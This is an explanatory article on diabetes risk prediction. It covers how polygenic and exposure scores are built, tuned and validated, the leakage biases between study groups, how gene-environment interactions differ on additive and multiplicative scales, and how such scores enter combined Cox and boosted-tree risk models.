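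The global parameter φ sets how strongly PRS-CS shrinks the estimated effects of all variants. As a rule of thumb, the square root of φ should be near the share of variants that affect the disease, so a φ of 0.01 suits a disease influenced by about a tenth of variants. Researchers can try several values and keep the best, or use an automatic version that estimates φ from the summary statistics.

Ge and colleagues used a panel of 503 Europeans from the 1000 Genomes Project. They divided the genome into 1,703 blocks of about 500 variants each, estimated the effects within each block together and assumed no correlation between blocks. Replacing the panel with 19,136 people from the biobank where they tested the scores improved accuracy only slightly. PRS-CS and LDpred predicted type 2 diabetes about equally well, and both did much better than clumping and thresholding.

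### Tuning, validation and leaks

Every method has settings, such as the p-value limit or φ. Researchers choose them in a second group of people, the tuning set, and measure the accuracy of the finished score in a third, the validation set. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *An Improved Genome-Wide Polygenic Score Model*, give a clear example. They made 16 candidate scores by clumping and thresholding and compared them in 182,422 UK Biobank participants. These are the four with the strictest limit on correlation (a squared correlation below 0.2):

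| p-value limit | Variants | AUC with age, sex and principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 363 | 0.706 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 750 | 0.715 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,616 | 0.736 |
| 0.05 | 25,454 | 0.792 |

Allowing more closely correlated variants made the scores worse. At the loosest p-value limit, raising the limit on squared correlation between variants to 0.8 doubled the number of variants to 50,224 but lowered the AUC to 0.760. The best score then had an AUC of 0.795 in the other 274,029 participants. Without age and sex, its AUC was 0.755, far above the 0.64 to 0.66 of other scores tested in UK Biobank at about that time, so the differences between the candidate scores are more informative than the AUC values themselves.

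The results are trustworthy only if the three groups are separate. Overlap between the GWAS and the validation set is the most harmful. Each estimated effect includes some chance error that depends on who took part in the GWAS. If several participants with diabetes happen to carry a harmless variant, it gets a positive weight, and those same participants then get higher scores. Across a million variants these errors add up, and the score partly reflects who was a case in the GWAS.

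*EraSOR* (Choi, Mak and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of including the same people in the GWAS and the validation set. It simulated a trait with no genetic basis, so any association with a score was false. The GWAS had 250,000 people and the validation set had 5,000. A highly significant association appeared in 16% of simulations when 250 people were in both, and in 90% when 500 were. For a disease affecting one person in ten, shared cases inflated the results far more than shared controls. Close relatives in the two groups also caused false results, especially when they shared an environment. In real data on LDL cholesterol, including UK Biobank in both the GWAS and the validation set raised the share of variation that the score seemed to explain from 10.2% to 20.5%.

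If the GWAS and the tuning set share participants, noise in the GWAS can look like signal during tuning, so researchers may choose settings that retain too much of it. This makes the score less accurate, although a separate validation set will still measure its accuracy correctly. If the tuning and validation sets overlap, the chosen settings look better than they are. This bias is small when researchers pick one of 16 scores and larger when they use the tuning set to estimate many weights.

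Leaks can also distort comparisons between ancestry groups. If all the shared participants have European ancestry, the leak inflates accuracy only for that group, and the gap between groups looks wider than it is.

The safest solution is to remove the shared people and their relatives. For *Improving type 2 diabetes polygenic risk scores*, Taylor, Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues (2025) ran a GWAS that included an earlier release of All of Us, and tuned one of their scores in Mexican and other Latino cohorts. They tested all the scores on 50,918 people who had entered the All of Us data later and had no close relatives in the earlier release. Researchers who download someone else's summary statistics often cannot check for shared people. *Calculating Polygenic Risk Scores (PRS) in UK Biobank*, a guide for epidemiologists, therefore recommends choosing a score whose source cohorts are unlikely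 to include the people under study. EraSOR, the software by Choi and colleagues, corrects the summary statistics instead. In the cholesterol example it brought the figure down to 9.2%, slightly below the true value. *Methods for modeling gene-environment interplay using polygenic risk scores*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that removing people works at least as well as such corrections.

### From three variants to seven million

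The first diabetes score of this kind had three variants, the only ones with well-established effects before the GWAS era. Weedon and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.58 with it in *Combining Information from Common Type 2 Diabetes Risk Polymorphisms Improves Disease Prediction* (2006), close to the AUC of the illustrative score above. By 2008, scores with 16 to 18 variants still had AUCs of only about 0.6. A later score with 62 variants reached 0.72 in an American cohort, but that model also included age and sex.

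All these scores used only significant variants. That rule excludes most false associations, but also thousands of real ones that the GWAS was too small to confirm. In 2018, research groups began publishing scores that included nonsignificant variants. Udler and colleagues compared two of these scores, one by Khera and colleagues and one by Mahajan and colleagues, with a 2019 score from the consumer testing company 23andMe.

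| | Khera | Mahajan | 23andMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the GWAS | 26,676 | 55,005 | 80,792 |
| Cases in the tuning set | 2,785 | 5,639 | 48,028 |
| Cases in the validation set | 5,853 | 13,480 | 9,008 |
| Method | LDpred | Clumping and thresholding | Fixed cut-offs |
| Variants | 6,917,436 | 171,249 | 1,244 |
| AUC of the score without age and sex | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The AUC hardly changed even though the number of variants varied more than 5,000-fold. 23andMe made up for its short list of variants with a much larger GWAS. It tuned the score on people who were also in that GWAS, but tested it on others. Udler and colleagues also found that 199 significant variants from Mahajan's GWAS predicted diabetes nearly as well as the 171,249 variants. A 2012 projection put the AUC much higher, at 0.79, for a GWAS not much larger than Mahajan's. Udler and colleagues suspect that the projection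 overestimated heritability.

There is still a good case for the short list, because significant variants are less likely to reflect differences in ancestry or environment that the GWAS did not fully correct for. The newest short lists are also stronger because larger studies have confirmed more variants. Prasad and colleagues report that known variants explain about half of the heritability of type 2 diabetes, up from a quarter in the first decade of GWAS. *Associations of polygenic risk scores for type 2 diabetes with metabolic measures* (2026) tested seven published scores in Pacific Islanders, and one with 1,289 variants performed only slightly worse than the two best, which each had more than a million.

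For prediction alone, scores that include many variants and shrink their weights usually perform best, and better coverage of the genome improves them further. Taylor and colleagues applied PRS-CS twice to the same GWAS. The odds ratio per SD of the score was 2.08 with the standard panel of about 1.1 million common variants and 2.34 with 2.3 million variants.

Even the larger panel omits most rare variants, including some with strong effects. One variant in the *HNF4A* gene raises the odds of diabetes about eightfold, yet both PRS-CS scores assigned its carriers roughly average genetic risk. Taylor and colleagues therefore also built a score using an advanced form of clumping and a panel of 79.5 million variants from 83,818 people. This score assigned the same carriers about three times the average odds. Among the 3,773 people in the test who carried at least one of the selected rare variants,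 its incremental AUC was 0.042, compared with 0.032 for the better PRS-CS score, but that PRS-CS score still performed slightly better in the whole test population.

### A test of 102 published scores

Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because each team chooses its own cohort and covariates. Brīvība and colleagues therefore tested all 102 diabetes scores listed in a public catalogue in September 2023 on the same 3,718 Latvians, 1,496 of whom had type 2 diabetes. No earlier diabetes score had used data from this population, so there was little risk that the people tested had also been used to build the scores.

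Of the 102 scores, 88% were associated with diabetes after correction for the number of tests. But their mean AUC was 0.597, compared with 0.693 in the original publications. Part of the drop is artificial, because some published figures include age, sex or other covariates and the Latvian ones do not. Brīvība and colleagues suspect that the highest published figures were inflated. When they excluded scores with a published AUC above 0.65, the correlation between published and measured values rose from 0.55 to 0.90.

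The best score had an AUC of 0.669 and an odds ratio per SD of 1.88. Adding it to age, sex and BMI raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.757. The top five scores all used PRS-CS or PRS-CSx, its extension to several ancestries. The top three also used the same GWAS, so the method alone may not explain their success. An LDpred score from that GWAS allows a more direct comparison of methods. It had 6.4 million variants, six times as many as the best score, but an AUC of only 0.643. However, the Latvian data lacked 13% of its variants, compared with 2% for the best score.

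Brīvība and colleagues also tried to improve on the published scores by tuning PRS-CS on 70% of the Latvians and testing it on the rest. Their score reached 0.672, statistically indistinguishable from the best published score. It worked best with a φ of 0.001, which they interpret as a sign that fewer variants affect diabetes than earlier work suggested. This evidence is weak because every other value they tried, except φ = 1, did about equally well. Tuning in the local population therefore added little for the Latvians, but they are genetically close to the Europeans who supplied the GWAS and the panel, and the developers of the best published score had used data from nearby Finland.

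### Scores for separate biological pathways

A single total doesn't show which biological processes raise a person's risk. Suppose variant A in the example impairs the beta cells, while B and C make tissues respond less to insulin. The person with a total 1.7 SDs above the mean would then be 2.2 SDs above the mean for beta-cell risk but 0.7 SDs below it for insulin resistance. Someone with low beta-cell risk and high genetic risk of insulin resistance could have the same total.

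To build pathway scores, researchers group diabetes variants by their associations with other traits, such as insulin levels, BMI, body fat distribution and blood lipids, and calculate a separate score for each group. Udler and colleagues sorted the variants into five clusters. Two concern insulin production (beta cell and proinsulin), and three concern insulin resistance (obesity, liver and lipid metabolism, and lipodystrophy, in which the body stores fat in the wrong places). Prasad and colleagues describe newer versions with eight and twelve clusters. The eight-cluster version assigns each variant to one cluster, while in the twelve-cluster version a variant can count towards several.

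Pathway scores are no better than a total score at predicting who will develop diabetes. Merino, Guasch-Ferré and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic scores, diet quality, and type 2 diabetes risk*, followed 35,759 American health professionals, almost all of them White, of whom 4,433 developed the disease. To avoid overlap with the existing scores, they ran a new GWAS in UK Biobank for their total score. The rate of diabetes was 29% higher for each SD increase in that score. For the pathway scores, the increase ranged from 9% for obesity to 26% for the beta cell. The models adjusted for BMI, which may partly explain why the obesity score was weak.

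Polygenic scores for specific disease mechanisms, such as insulin deficiency and lipodystrophy, are mainly used to distinguish among people who have, or will develop, type 2 diabetes. Prasad and colleagues report that in British South Asians, high genetic risk of insulin deficiency and lipodystrophy was associated with earlier diabetes, faster progression to complications and a poorer response to medication. Chinese patients of normal weight had higher beta-cell and lipodystrophy scores than overweight patients. A clinical score that relies heavily on BMI can miss these normal-weight patients.

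Pathway scores are not ready for clinical use. Researchers have detailed measurements of insulin and body fat for relatively few people, so they are unsure which pathway many variants belong to. The clusters also include only known variants. Most people with diabetes have raised risk in several pathways at once, and there is no clear boundary between types of the disease.

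## How exposures and living conditions are scored

DNA accounts for only part of the risk of type 2 diabetes. To measure some of the rest, researchers build an exposure score, a weighted sum of non-genetic factors such as diet, sleep, income and pollutants. Some papers call it a polyexposure score. The arithmetic is the same as for a polygenic score, with questionnaire answers in place of variants:

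E = Σ (weight × answer)

A yes-or-no answer counts as 1 or 0. A question with several options, such as the type of milk a person drinks, has a separate weight for each option.

Exposures are harder to score than genetic variants because a variant is correlated mainly with nearby variants, whereas an exposure such as income is correlated with smoking, diet, housing, sleep and much else.

### From a hundred questions to a dozen

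He and Patel (2022), in *Software Application Profile*, describe a program that builds exposure scores. It first screens exposures much as a genome-wide association study (GWAS) screens genetic variants. The program estimates each exposure's association with the disease separately, excluding people who did not answer that question, and then corrects the p-values for the number of exposures tested. Analysts can adjust for covariates such as age and sex.

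The exposures that pass the screen go through three more steps, each in a different group of participants. In group A, the program fits all the weights together using the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights. If the exposures were uncorrelated and on the same scale, the penalty would move every weight towards zero by the same amount. A shift of 0.05 would change weights of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.03 to 0.25, 0.03 and 0, and the third exposure would drop out. In group B, the program refits the remaining exposures without the penalty and removes non-significant ones until every remaining p-value is below 0.05. This checks the selection in new people and gives the final weights. The program uses group C only to test the finished score.

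The list depends on the settings. In UK Biobank, an earlier version of the method kept 12 of 111 candidate factors for type 2 diabetes, while the program kept 20 of 109. He and Patel also tried a version that let pairs of exposures modify each other's effects. It had 74 terms and a C-index of 0.700, lower than the simpler score's 0.751, probably because it fitted chance patterns in the training data.

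An exposure dropped from a score may still be harmful. Of the 12 scores that He and Patel built for various diseases and traits, only one included nitrogen dioxide and only one included fine particles. Air pollution varies with where people live, so income and home ownership can take much of the weight it would otherwise get in a score. The program also leaves out people with missing answers, and those who decline to give their income may differ from those who report it.

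Some researchers avoid fitted weights. In *Associations of polysocial risk score, lifestyle and genetic factors*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022) counted how many of 12 social factors applied to each of 319,832 UK Biobank participants. A count gives minor and severe disadvantages equal weight, but because these weights are not estimated from the data, they cannot fit chance patterns in it.

### Exposures and genes compared in UK Biobank

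The 12-factor score comes from *Comparisons of Polyexposure, Polygenic, and Clinical Risk Scores in Risk Prediction* (He, Lakhani and colleagues, 2021). The study included 356,621 unrelated White British participants who had no diabetes diagnosis and a normal HbA1c at recruitment, of whom 7,513 later developed the disease. The C-statistic it reports is another name for the C-index.

| Score | Contents | C-statistic | Risk in the top 10% relative to everyone else |
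|---|---|---|---|
| Polygenic | Over 6 million variants | 0.709 | 2.00 |
| Exposure | 12 non-genetic factors | 0.762 | 5.90 |
| Clinical | 8 established risk factors | 0.839 | 9.97 |

The exposure score includes alcohol, past smoking, household income, insomnia, snoring, tea, type of milk, type of spread, foods the person avoids, major dietary changes in the past five years and body size at age 10 compared with other children. *Shared exposure liability of type 2 diabetes and other chronic conditions* (He and Patel, 2022) lists most of these factors.

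The figure of 0.709 almost certainly reflects more than DNA, since other polygenic scores tested in UK Biobank at about that time had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 without age and sex. The same team's later models include age, sex, assessment centre and principal components. For diabetes, a model with only these covariates had a C-index of about 0.66. (The paper prints 0.611, which must be a mistake because it is outside the confidence interval of 0.654 to 0.668.) If the covariates performed as well in the 2021 study, the polygenic score added about 0.05 and the exposure score about 0.10.

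The comparison of the top 10% may also favour the exposure score. In *Shared exposure liability*, He and Patel divided about 66,000 participants into tenths by each score. The median age rose from 48 in the lowest tenth of the exposure score to 63 in the highest, and the share of men rose from 15% to 73%. The polygenic score showed no such pattern. A dozen answers about food, sleep and income could hardly separate people so sharply by age and sex, so the calculated exposure scores probably included weights for both. After adjustment for age and sex, people in the top tenth of the exposure score developed diabetes at 3.78 times the rate of everyone else, compared with 2.13 times for the polygenic score. The exposure score still predicted better, but by less than the 2021 figures suggest.

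The exposure score also has a timing advantage over a genetic score. Participants answered the questions in middle age or later, so some answers may already have reflected the early stages of disease, which do not change the DNA a person inherits.

### Predictors that need not be causes

An exposure score can predict diabetes well even if none of the exposures in it cause the disease. For example, employment status was the only exposure that appeared in all 12 scores in *Software Application Profile*, including the one for height. Having a job cannot make an adult taller, so it is more plausible that childhood nutrition and family circumstances affect both height and employment.

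Answers about diet are especially hard to interpret, because people often change what they eat after a doctor warns them. Suppose doctors have advised 1,000 of 10,000 people to eat better because they are at high risk, and changing diet cuts anyone's risk by a quarter.

| | Advised by a doctor | Not advised | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed diet | 600 people, 15% risk | 1,800 people, 2.25% risk | 5.4% risk |
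| Did not change diet | 400 people, 20% risk | 7,200 people, 3% risk | 3.9% risk |

People who changed their diet have a higher risk overall, even though the change protected them. An exposure score would therefore give dietary change a positive weight, which would improve its predictions, but anyone who took the weight as advice would avoid a change that lowers their risk.

He et al. reduced this problem by excluding people whose HbA1c was already raised. But doctors also recommend dietary changes for high cholesterol, high blood pressure and excess weight, all of which are associated with later diabetes. Choosing low-fat milk or spread could reflect such advice, income or a general concern with health.

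The diabetes exposure score also predicts other diseases, including chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease caused mainly by smoking. He and Patel found that each step up by a tenth of the score was associated with a 40% higher rate of diabetes and a 34% higher rate of COPD. For the polygenic score, the increases were 15% and 3%. They interpret this as evidence that the diseases share environmental risks. The finding also suggests that much of the exposure score measures smoking and social disadvantage, which harm health in many ways, and that relatively little of it is specific to diabetes.

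Adjusting for income, education and other differences helps only as far as researchers have measured them well. In September 2026, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to research looking at ultra-processed food, physical activity, genetic susceptibility* collected comments on a study of 56,964 UK Biobank participants, 926 of whom developed diabetes. According to publicity for the study, eating less ultra-processed food and being active could cut the risk by up to 70%. Marie Spreckley, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that this figure came from comparing two groups who may have differed in other ways, and was not the reduction one person could expect from changing their habits.

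Trials such as the Diabetes Prevention Program provide causal evidence that diet, exercise and weight loss lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. No comparable evidence supports changing the type of spread people use or the amount of tea they drink.

### Whether an answer means the same in another group

The study by He and colleagues included only White British people, so its results cannot show whether the same 12 factors would predict diabetes in other groups. In *Questionnaire-based polyexposure assessment outperforms polygenic scores for classification of type 2 diabetes*, Akhtari, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) used a more diverse American cohort, the Personalized Environment and Genes Study. They tested exposures one at a time, adjusting for age, sex, race, BMI and household income, and found 76 associated with diabetes. These included asbestos and coal dust, which earlier research had not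 linked to the disease.

They then compared a 13-variable exposure score, a clinical score and a polygenic score. The clinical score combined BMI, prediabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and the polygenic score used weights developed from several ancestry groups in UK Biobank. The exposure score was more strongly associated with diabetes than the polygenic score and improved the classification of participants more. However, unlike He and colleagues, who predicted incident cases, they studied prevalent cases, so some participants may have changed their habits because of the disease.

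The results for all three scores differed by race. Differences in linkage disequilibrium and variant frequencies are one possible explanation for the polygenic score, but they cannot explain the differences in the exposure score, which uses no genetic data.

One possible reason is that the same answer can reflect different circumstances in different ancestry groups. Most adults of northern European descent can digest lactose, so avoiding milk may reflect a health problem or a deliberate diet. In East Asian and many African populations, most adults digest lactose poorly, so avoiding milk is common. A risk score with weights estimated in White British people would treat both answers as the same exposure. BMI has a similar problem, since South Asian adults tend to develop diabetes at a lower BMI than White adults.

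Researchers can check whether the weights differ between groups by fitting them separately in each group. This requires many diabetes cases, and UK Biobank has relatively few among its Black participants, so an analysis could easily miss a real difference in the weight of one questionnaire item.

All of Us has enough data to measure deprivation. Lam and colleagues used two deprivation indices, each scored from 0 to 1. The neighbourhood index combines six census measures for each postal area, including poverty, education, health insurance and vacant housing. The individual index uses participants' own answers about income, home ownership, insurance, employment and education. The correlation between the two was only 0.26, so the neighbourhood index is a poor substitute for asking people about their circumstances.

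The association between the neighbourhood index and diabetes depended heavily on who was in the analysis. These odds ratios, calculated from Lam and colleagues' coefficients, are for a 0.1 rise in the index and are adjusted for age and sex.

| Participants | Odds ratio | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups together | 1.29 | Yes |
| White | 1.08 | Yes |
| Asian | 1.09 | No |
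| Hispanic | 0.96 | No |
| Black | 0.93 | Yes |

The association between area deprivation and diabetes is much stronger in the whole sample than in any single group. Black and Hispanic participants live in more deprived areas on average and have more diabetes, so a deprivation index fitted to everyone is partly a marker of race and ethnicity. An exposure score trained on the whole sample would give deprivation a large weight, and among Black participants it would tend to rank the risk of people from poorer areas too high.

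In UK Biobank, the same research group had earlier found the opposite pattern, with deprivation and non-European ancestry reinforcing each other's association with diabetes. The British health service is free to use, so poverty may cause fewer missed diagnoses there than in the United States. To explain the American result, Lam and colleagues also point to the income limits on Medicaid and food assistance, which may leave slightly better-off people without help that the very poorest get, and to some research suggesting that Black Americans face more discrimination as their social status rises. Immigration may play a part among Hispanic participants, because immigrants are often healthier than their income would predict. Among participants born in the United States, the effect of deprivation no longer differed significantly between Hispanic and White people.

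### When genes and exposures interact

A gene-environment interaction means that the effect of an exposure depends on a person's genes. *New Insights into Polygenic Score–Lifestyle Interactions for Cardiometabolic Risk Factors* notes that one can equally describe it as a genetic effect that depends on the exposure. Whether an interaction exists can also depend on how researchers measure the effect. Take four groups with these risks of diabetes:

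| | Low genetic risk | High genetic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy diet | 2% | 4% |
| Unhealthy diet | 6% | 10% |

On the additive scale, which compares differences in risk, an unhealthy diet adds 4 percentage points at low genetic risk and 6 at high genetic risk, so the interaction is positive. On the multiplicative scale, which compares ratios, the same diet multiplies the risk by 3 at low genetic risk and by 2.5 at high genetic risk, so the interaction is negative. With no interaction, people with high genetic risk and an unhealthy diet would have a risk of 8% on the additive scale (6 + 4 − 2) and 12% on the multiplicative scale (6 × 4 / 2).

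Researchers often measure additive interaction with the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI. It is calculated from each group's risk relative to the group with neither risk factor:

RERI = RR(both) − RR(diet only) − RR(genes only) + 1

The combination adds 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1 percentage point of risk beyond the separate effects, equal to the total risk in the healthiest group.

The additive scale is more useful for deciding whom to help, because it shows how many cases a change might prevent. If the diet in the example causes the difference in risk, improving it would prevent 6 cases per 100 people at high genetic risk and 4 per 100 at low risk. Most prediction models work on the multiplicative scale, so people at high genetic risk may have more to gain even when a paper reports "no interaction".

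A healthy lifestyle can be associated with a similar relative reduction in diabetes risk at low and high genetic risk, but a larger absolute reduction at high genetic risk. *Genetic risk, adherence to a healthy lifestyle, and type 2 diabetes risk*, which covered about 550,000 Chinese adults in two Asian cohorts, found that people with a healthy lifestyle had 0.39 times the diabetes rate of those with an unhealthy one at low genetic risk, and 0.43 times at high genetic risk. If 10% of people with high genetic risk and an unhealthy lifestyle developed diabetes, the study's ratios imply that about 4.3% of those with a healthy lifestyle would, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. At low genetic risk, about 6.4% of people with an unhealthy lifestyle and 2.5% of those with a healthy one would develop diabetes, a difference of 3.9 points.

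Merino and colleagues tested both scales for diet in their study of American health professionals. Participants filled in a 131-item food questionnaire every four years, and the researchers averaged the results, which gives a better picture of long-term diet than UK Biobank's single assessment. They scored diet quality from 0 to 110, with points for eating foods such as vegetables, whole grains and nuts, and for eating little processed meat or sugar. Each 10-point decrease was associated with a 13% higher rate of diabetes. A poor diet was associated with a rate about 30% higher than a good one, whatever the person's polygenic score.

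Merino and colleagues found no significant interaction between diet and polygenic score on either the multiplicative scale (p = 0.69) or the additive scale (p = 0.30). Both effects were modest, so the rates expected without interaction are similar on the two scales. If a poor diet and a high polygenic score each raise the rate by 30%, the expected rate for people with both is 1.60 times the baseline on the additive scale and 1.69 times on the multiplicative scale. Distinguishing between these requires a great deal of data. Because nearly all the participants were White, the result provides little evidence about other groups.

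Physical activity may interact with genetic risk. The preprint of *Association of genetic risk and physical activity with incident type 2 diabetes* analysed step counts from wearable devices for 9,501 All of Us participants. The published version (2026) reports a relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36) and attributes 15% of the excess risk to the interaction. People who own such devices and share their data are an unusual group, but the pattern was similar when the researchers used self-reported activity.

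Georgia Tech's *Beyond DNA* describes a 2026 study of more than 400,000 UK Biobank participants that found widespread interactions between exposures and polygenic scores across many diseases. Greg Gibson, one of the study's researchers, says that people with low genetic risk in disadvantaged environments face risks similar to those of people with high genetic risk in better circumstances. This would also be true without an interaction if genes and environment had effects of about the same size. In the example above, if diet and genes each tripled the risk, the groups with only one risk factor would have similar risks.

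An apparent interaction can also arise from reverse causation. *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits* found that people who ate a lot of beef were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be obese, largely regardless of their polygenic score for BMI, but that the association between slow walking and obesity was stronger at higher scores. Because obesity makes people walk more slowly, this doesn't establish that brisk walking protects people with a high score. *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations* found that polygenic scores for diabetes work better in younger and leaner people.

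### The 2026 reports that lifestyle outweighs genes

Zhao, Hatzikotoulas and colleagues classified UK Biobank participants' lifestyles as healthy, intermediate or unhealthy based on smoking, BMI, physical activity and diet (*Associations of Combined Genetic and Lifestyle Risks With Incident Type 2 Diabetes*, preprint 2024; published in *Diabetes*, April 2026). They also divided participants into thirds using a polygenic score with 783 variants. Of the 332,251 participants, 13,128 developed diabetes over a median follow-up of 13.6 years.

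The UMass Amherst press release *Over Half of Type 2 Diabetes Cases Could Be Preventable* reports that people with the least healthy lifestyles were nearly seven times as likely to develop diabetes as those with the healthiest. People in the top third for genetic risk were 2.6 times as likely to develop it as those in the bottom third.

BMI, which is partly inherited, contributed most to the lifestyle effect. *Genetic predisposition to adiposity, and type 2 diabetes* studied 220,703 White British participants and estimated that lifestyle and obesity together explained 92% of the association between a polygenic score for BMI and diabetes. Obesity accounted for most of this, while diet, activity, sleep, smoking and alcohol explained only 2% of the association. Some of what Zhao and colleagues count as lifestyle is therefore a pathway through which genes act. Diet, which people can change more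 directly than BMI, had the smallest independent effect of their four factors.

The genetic figure also depends on how strongly the score predicts diabetes. If the score follows a bell curve, a ratio of 2.6 between the top and bottom thirds corresponds to roughly 1.54 per SD. The genome-wide score that Ritchie and colleagues tested in UK Biobank had a hazard ratio of 1.80 per SD for new cases, which would give a ratio of about 3.6 between the same thirds. That would be closer to the lifestyle figure but still below it.

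The abstract's hazard ratios for an unhealthy lifestyle, which range from 7.11 to 16.33 across the genetic groups, are also easy to misread. The preprint shows that both numbers use people with low genetic risk and a healthy lifestyle as the comparison group, so 16.33 combines the effects of lifestyle and genes. Dividing it by 2.6, the hazard ratio for high genetic risk, gives about 6.3 for lifestyle alone in that group, slightly less than the 7.11 at low risk. On the additive scale, the combined effect is nearly twice the 8.7 expected without interaction (7.11 + 2.6 − 1). As in the Chinese cohorts, lifestyle had a similar relative effect in each genetic group but a much larger absolute effect at high genetic risk.

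Press coverage introduced further errors. Gesund.at's *Diabetes* (2026), a report on an Austrian medical news site, gives the highest hazard ratio as 17.33 and attributes the nearly sevenfold difference to body weight alone. It also states that lifestyle and genes contribute to diabetes in a ratio of 55 to 45. This seems to misread Zhao and colleagues' estimate that about 55% of cases would have been prevented if everyone had had a healthy lifestyle. The remaining 45% is not the genetic share, because many cases occur only when both causes are present. By the ratios above, a healthy lifestyle would prevent about 84% of cases among people with high genetic risk and an unhealthy lifestyle, and low genetic risk would prevent about 56% of the same cases, so the two shares add up to 140%.

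The 55% estimate also assumes that the associations are entirely causal and that everyone could reach the healthy category, which required at least three of four healthy factors. According to the preprint, trends were similar in people of non-European ancestry, but many combinations of genetic risk and lifestyle had too few participants for a reliable analysis. UMass Amherst describes the results in stronger terms, as consistent across several ancestry groups and therefore broadly applicable.

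## Combining genes, exposures and clinical measurements

A doctor deciding whether to order a blood test needs one figure, such as a 9% chance of diabetes within ten years. Adding up separate estimates from genes, exposures and clinical measurements would count some of the risk twice. For example, people with a high polygenic score are also more likely to have a diabetic parent and a raised HbA1c. Researchers therefore fit one model to all the predictors together, usually with Cox regression or boosted trees, and use it to calculate a single probability.

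### From a weighted sum to a ten-year risk

Cox regression models the hazard, the rate at which people who are still free of diabetes develop it. Each risk factor multiplies this rate by a constant amount:

hazard at time t = h₀(t) × exp(η)

Here h₀(t) is the rate for a reference person with average risk factors, and η is a weighted sum of the differences between someone's risk factors and the reference person's. To find the weights, software goes through the diagnoses in order of date and compares each newly diagnosed person with everyone still under observation and free of diabetes. If three people are being compared and their values of exp(η) are 3, 1 and 1, the first has a 3 in 5 chance of being the one diagnosed. The software chooses the weights that make the actual order of diagnoses most probable. People who die or move away drop out of later comparisons.

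These comparisons cancel out h₀(t), so the weights contain no information about how common diabetes is. Analysts estimate that separately as the baseline survival, S₀, which is the reference person's probability of staying free of diabetes for, say, ten years. Then

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η)

*Quantifying the utility of type 2 diabetes polygenic risk score* (Hanson, Kobes and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic hazard ratios from about 21,000 African Americans and European Americans in four cohorts. The example below applies them to a person with above-average values, assuming an S₀ of 0.97.

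| Risk factor | Difference from average | Effect on the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 5 units higher | 1.08⁵ = 1.47 |
| Fasting glucose | 0.5 mmol/L higher | 4.00^0.5 = 2.00 |
| Polygenic score | 5,000 risk alleles higher | 1.50 |
| All three | | 4.41 |

This person's ten-year risk is 1 − 0.97^4.41, or 12.6%. With an average polygenic score it would be 8.6%.

An exposure score can be added to the sum in the same way, but most combined models include a few exposures directly instead. QDiabetes, for example, includes smoking and neighbourhood deprivation.

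### The same formula in another population

Suppose a model has an S₀ of 0.97 and a hazard ratio of 1.80 per SD of the polygenic score, the ratio Ritchie and colleagues found for new cases in UK Biobank. In another ancestry group, the true ratio might be only 1.3, and the risk for someone with an average score might be higher, at 8%.

| Polygenic score | Predicted risk | True risk, same base rate | True risk, higher base rate |
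|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs above average | 9.4% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Average | 3.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 SDs below average | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

With the same base rate, the model predicts nearly twice the true risk for people with high scores and half the true risk for people with low scores. With the higher base rate, it underestimates everyone's risk, and the error is worst for people with low scores, whose true risk is five times the prediction. Correcting S₀ alone would fix the prediction for people with average scores, but not for those with high or low scores.

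The average score can also differ between groups. On the best of the eight scores that Hanson and colleagues tested, African Americans averaged more than four SDs above European Americans. At a hazard ratio of 1.50 per 5,000 risk alleles, this difference would imply nearly four times the rate of diabetes. The actual rate, adjusted for age and sex, was 1.93 times as high, and non-genetic causes may explain much of that excess. With an S₀ of 0.97 for European Americans, the uncorrected score would give an average African American a risk of about 11%, compared with 6% based on the actual rates.

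Hanson and colleagues attribute the difference in scores at least partly to biases in how researchers derive the scores. They removed most of the difference by adjusting the score for principal components calculated from the 1000 Genomes Project. This adjustment puts the groups on a common scale, but it can't correct a hazard ratio that is too high or a baseline survival from the wrong population.

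### How boosted trees differ

A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their BMI is over 30 and whether they are over 50. Everyone who reaches the same branch gets the same adjustment to their predicted risk. In boosting, the first tree improves on a common starting estimate, the second corrects some of the remaining errors, and the process continues for perhaps hundreds of trees. The total, F, is usually a log-odds, which converts to a probability:

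risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−F))

If everyone starts at −3.0, their initial risk is 4.7%. Someone whose adjustments add up to +1.0 ends at −2.0, a risk of 11.9%.

Boosted trees can detect that a polygenic score matters more in younger people without an analyst specifying this, because later splits in a tree can depend on earlier ones. A Cox model needs an added interaction term to do the same. But standard boosted trees require data on whether each person had diabetes by a fixed date, which may be unknown for people who leave a biobank or health plan early.

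Boosted trees can also greatly overestimate risk. Because few people develop diabetes within five years, analysts often give cases extra weight during training. If each case counts 19 times, a true risk of 5% becomes a predicted risk of 50%. The model may still rank people well by risk, but analysts must rescale its predictions before doctors can use them as absolute risks.

The choice of algorithm may matter less than the data. *Improving T2D machine learning-based prediction accuracy with SNPs and younger age* (2025) compared six algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. All six had AUCs above 0.91 in 31,620 UK Biobank participants when they used both clinical and genetic data. Genetic data improved the models only modestly, and clinical factors such as family history and high blood pressure remained the strongest predictors.

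### Adding a score built from 44 others to QDiabetes

Ritchie and colleagues tested how much a polygenic score adds to QDiabetes, a risk model that British guidelines recommend for finding people at high risk. Their score, called a metaPRS, combines 44 scores. Ten come from GWAS of type 2 diabetes in various ancestry groups, and 34 from GWAS of its risk factors. A variant that affects diabetes through a risk factor may be easier to detect in a study of that factor.

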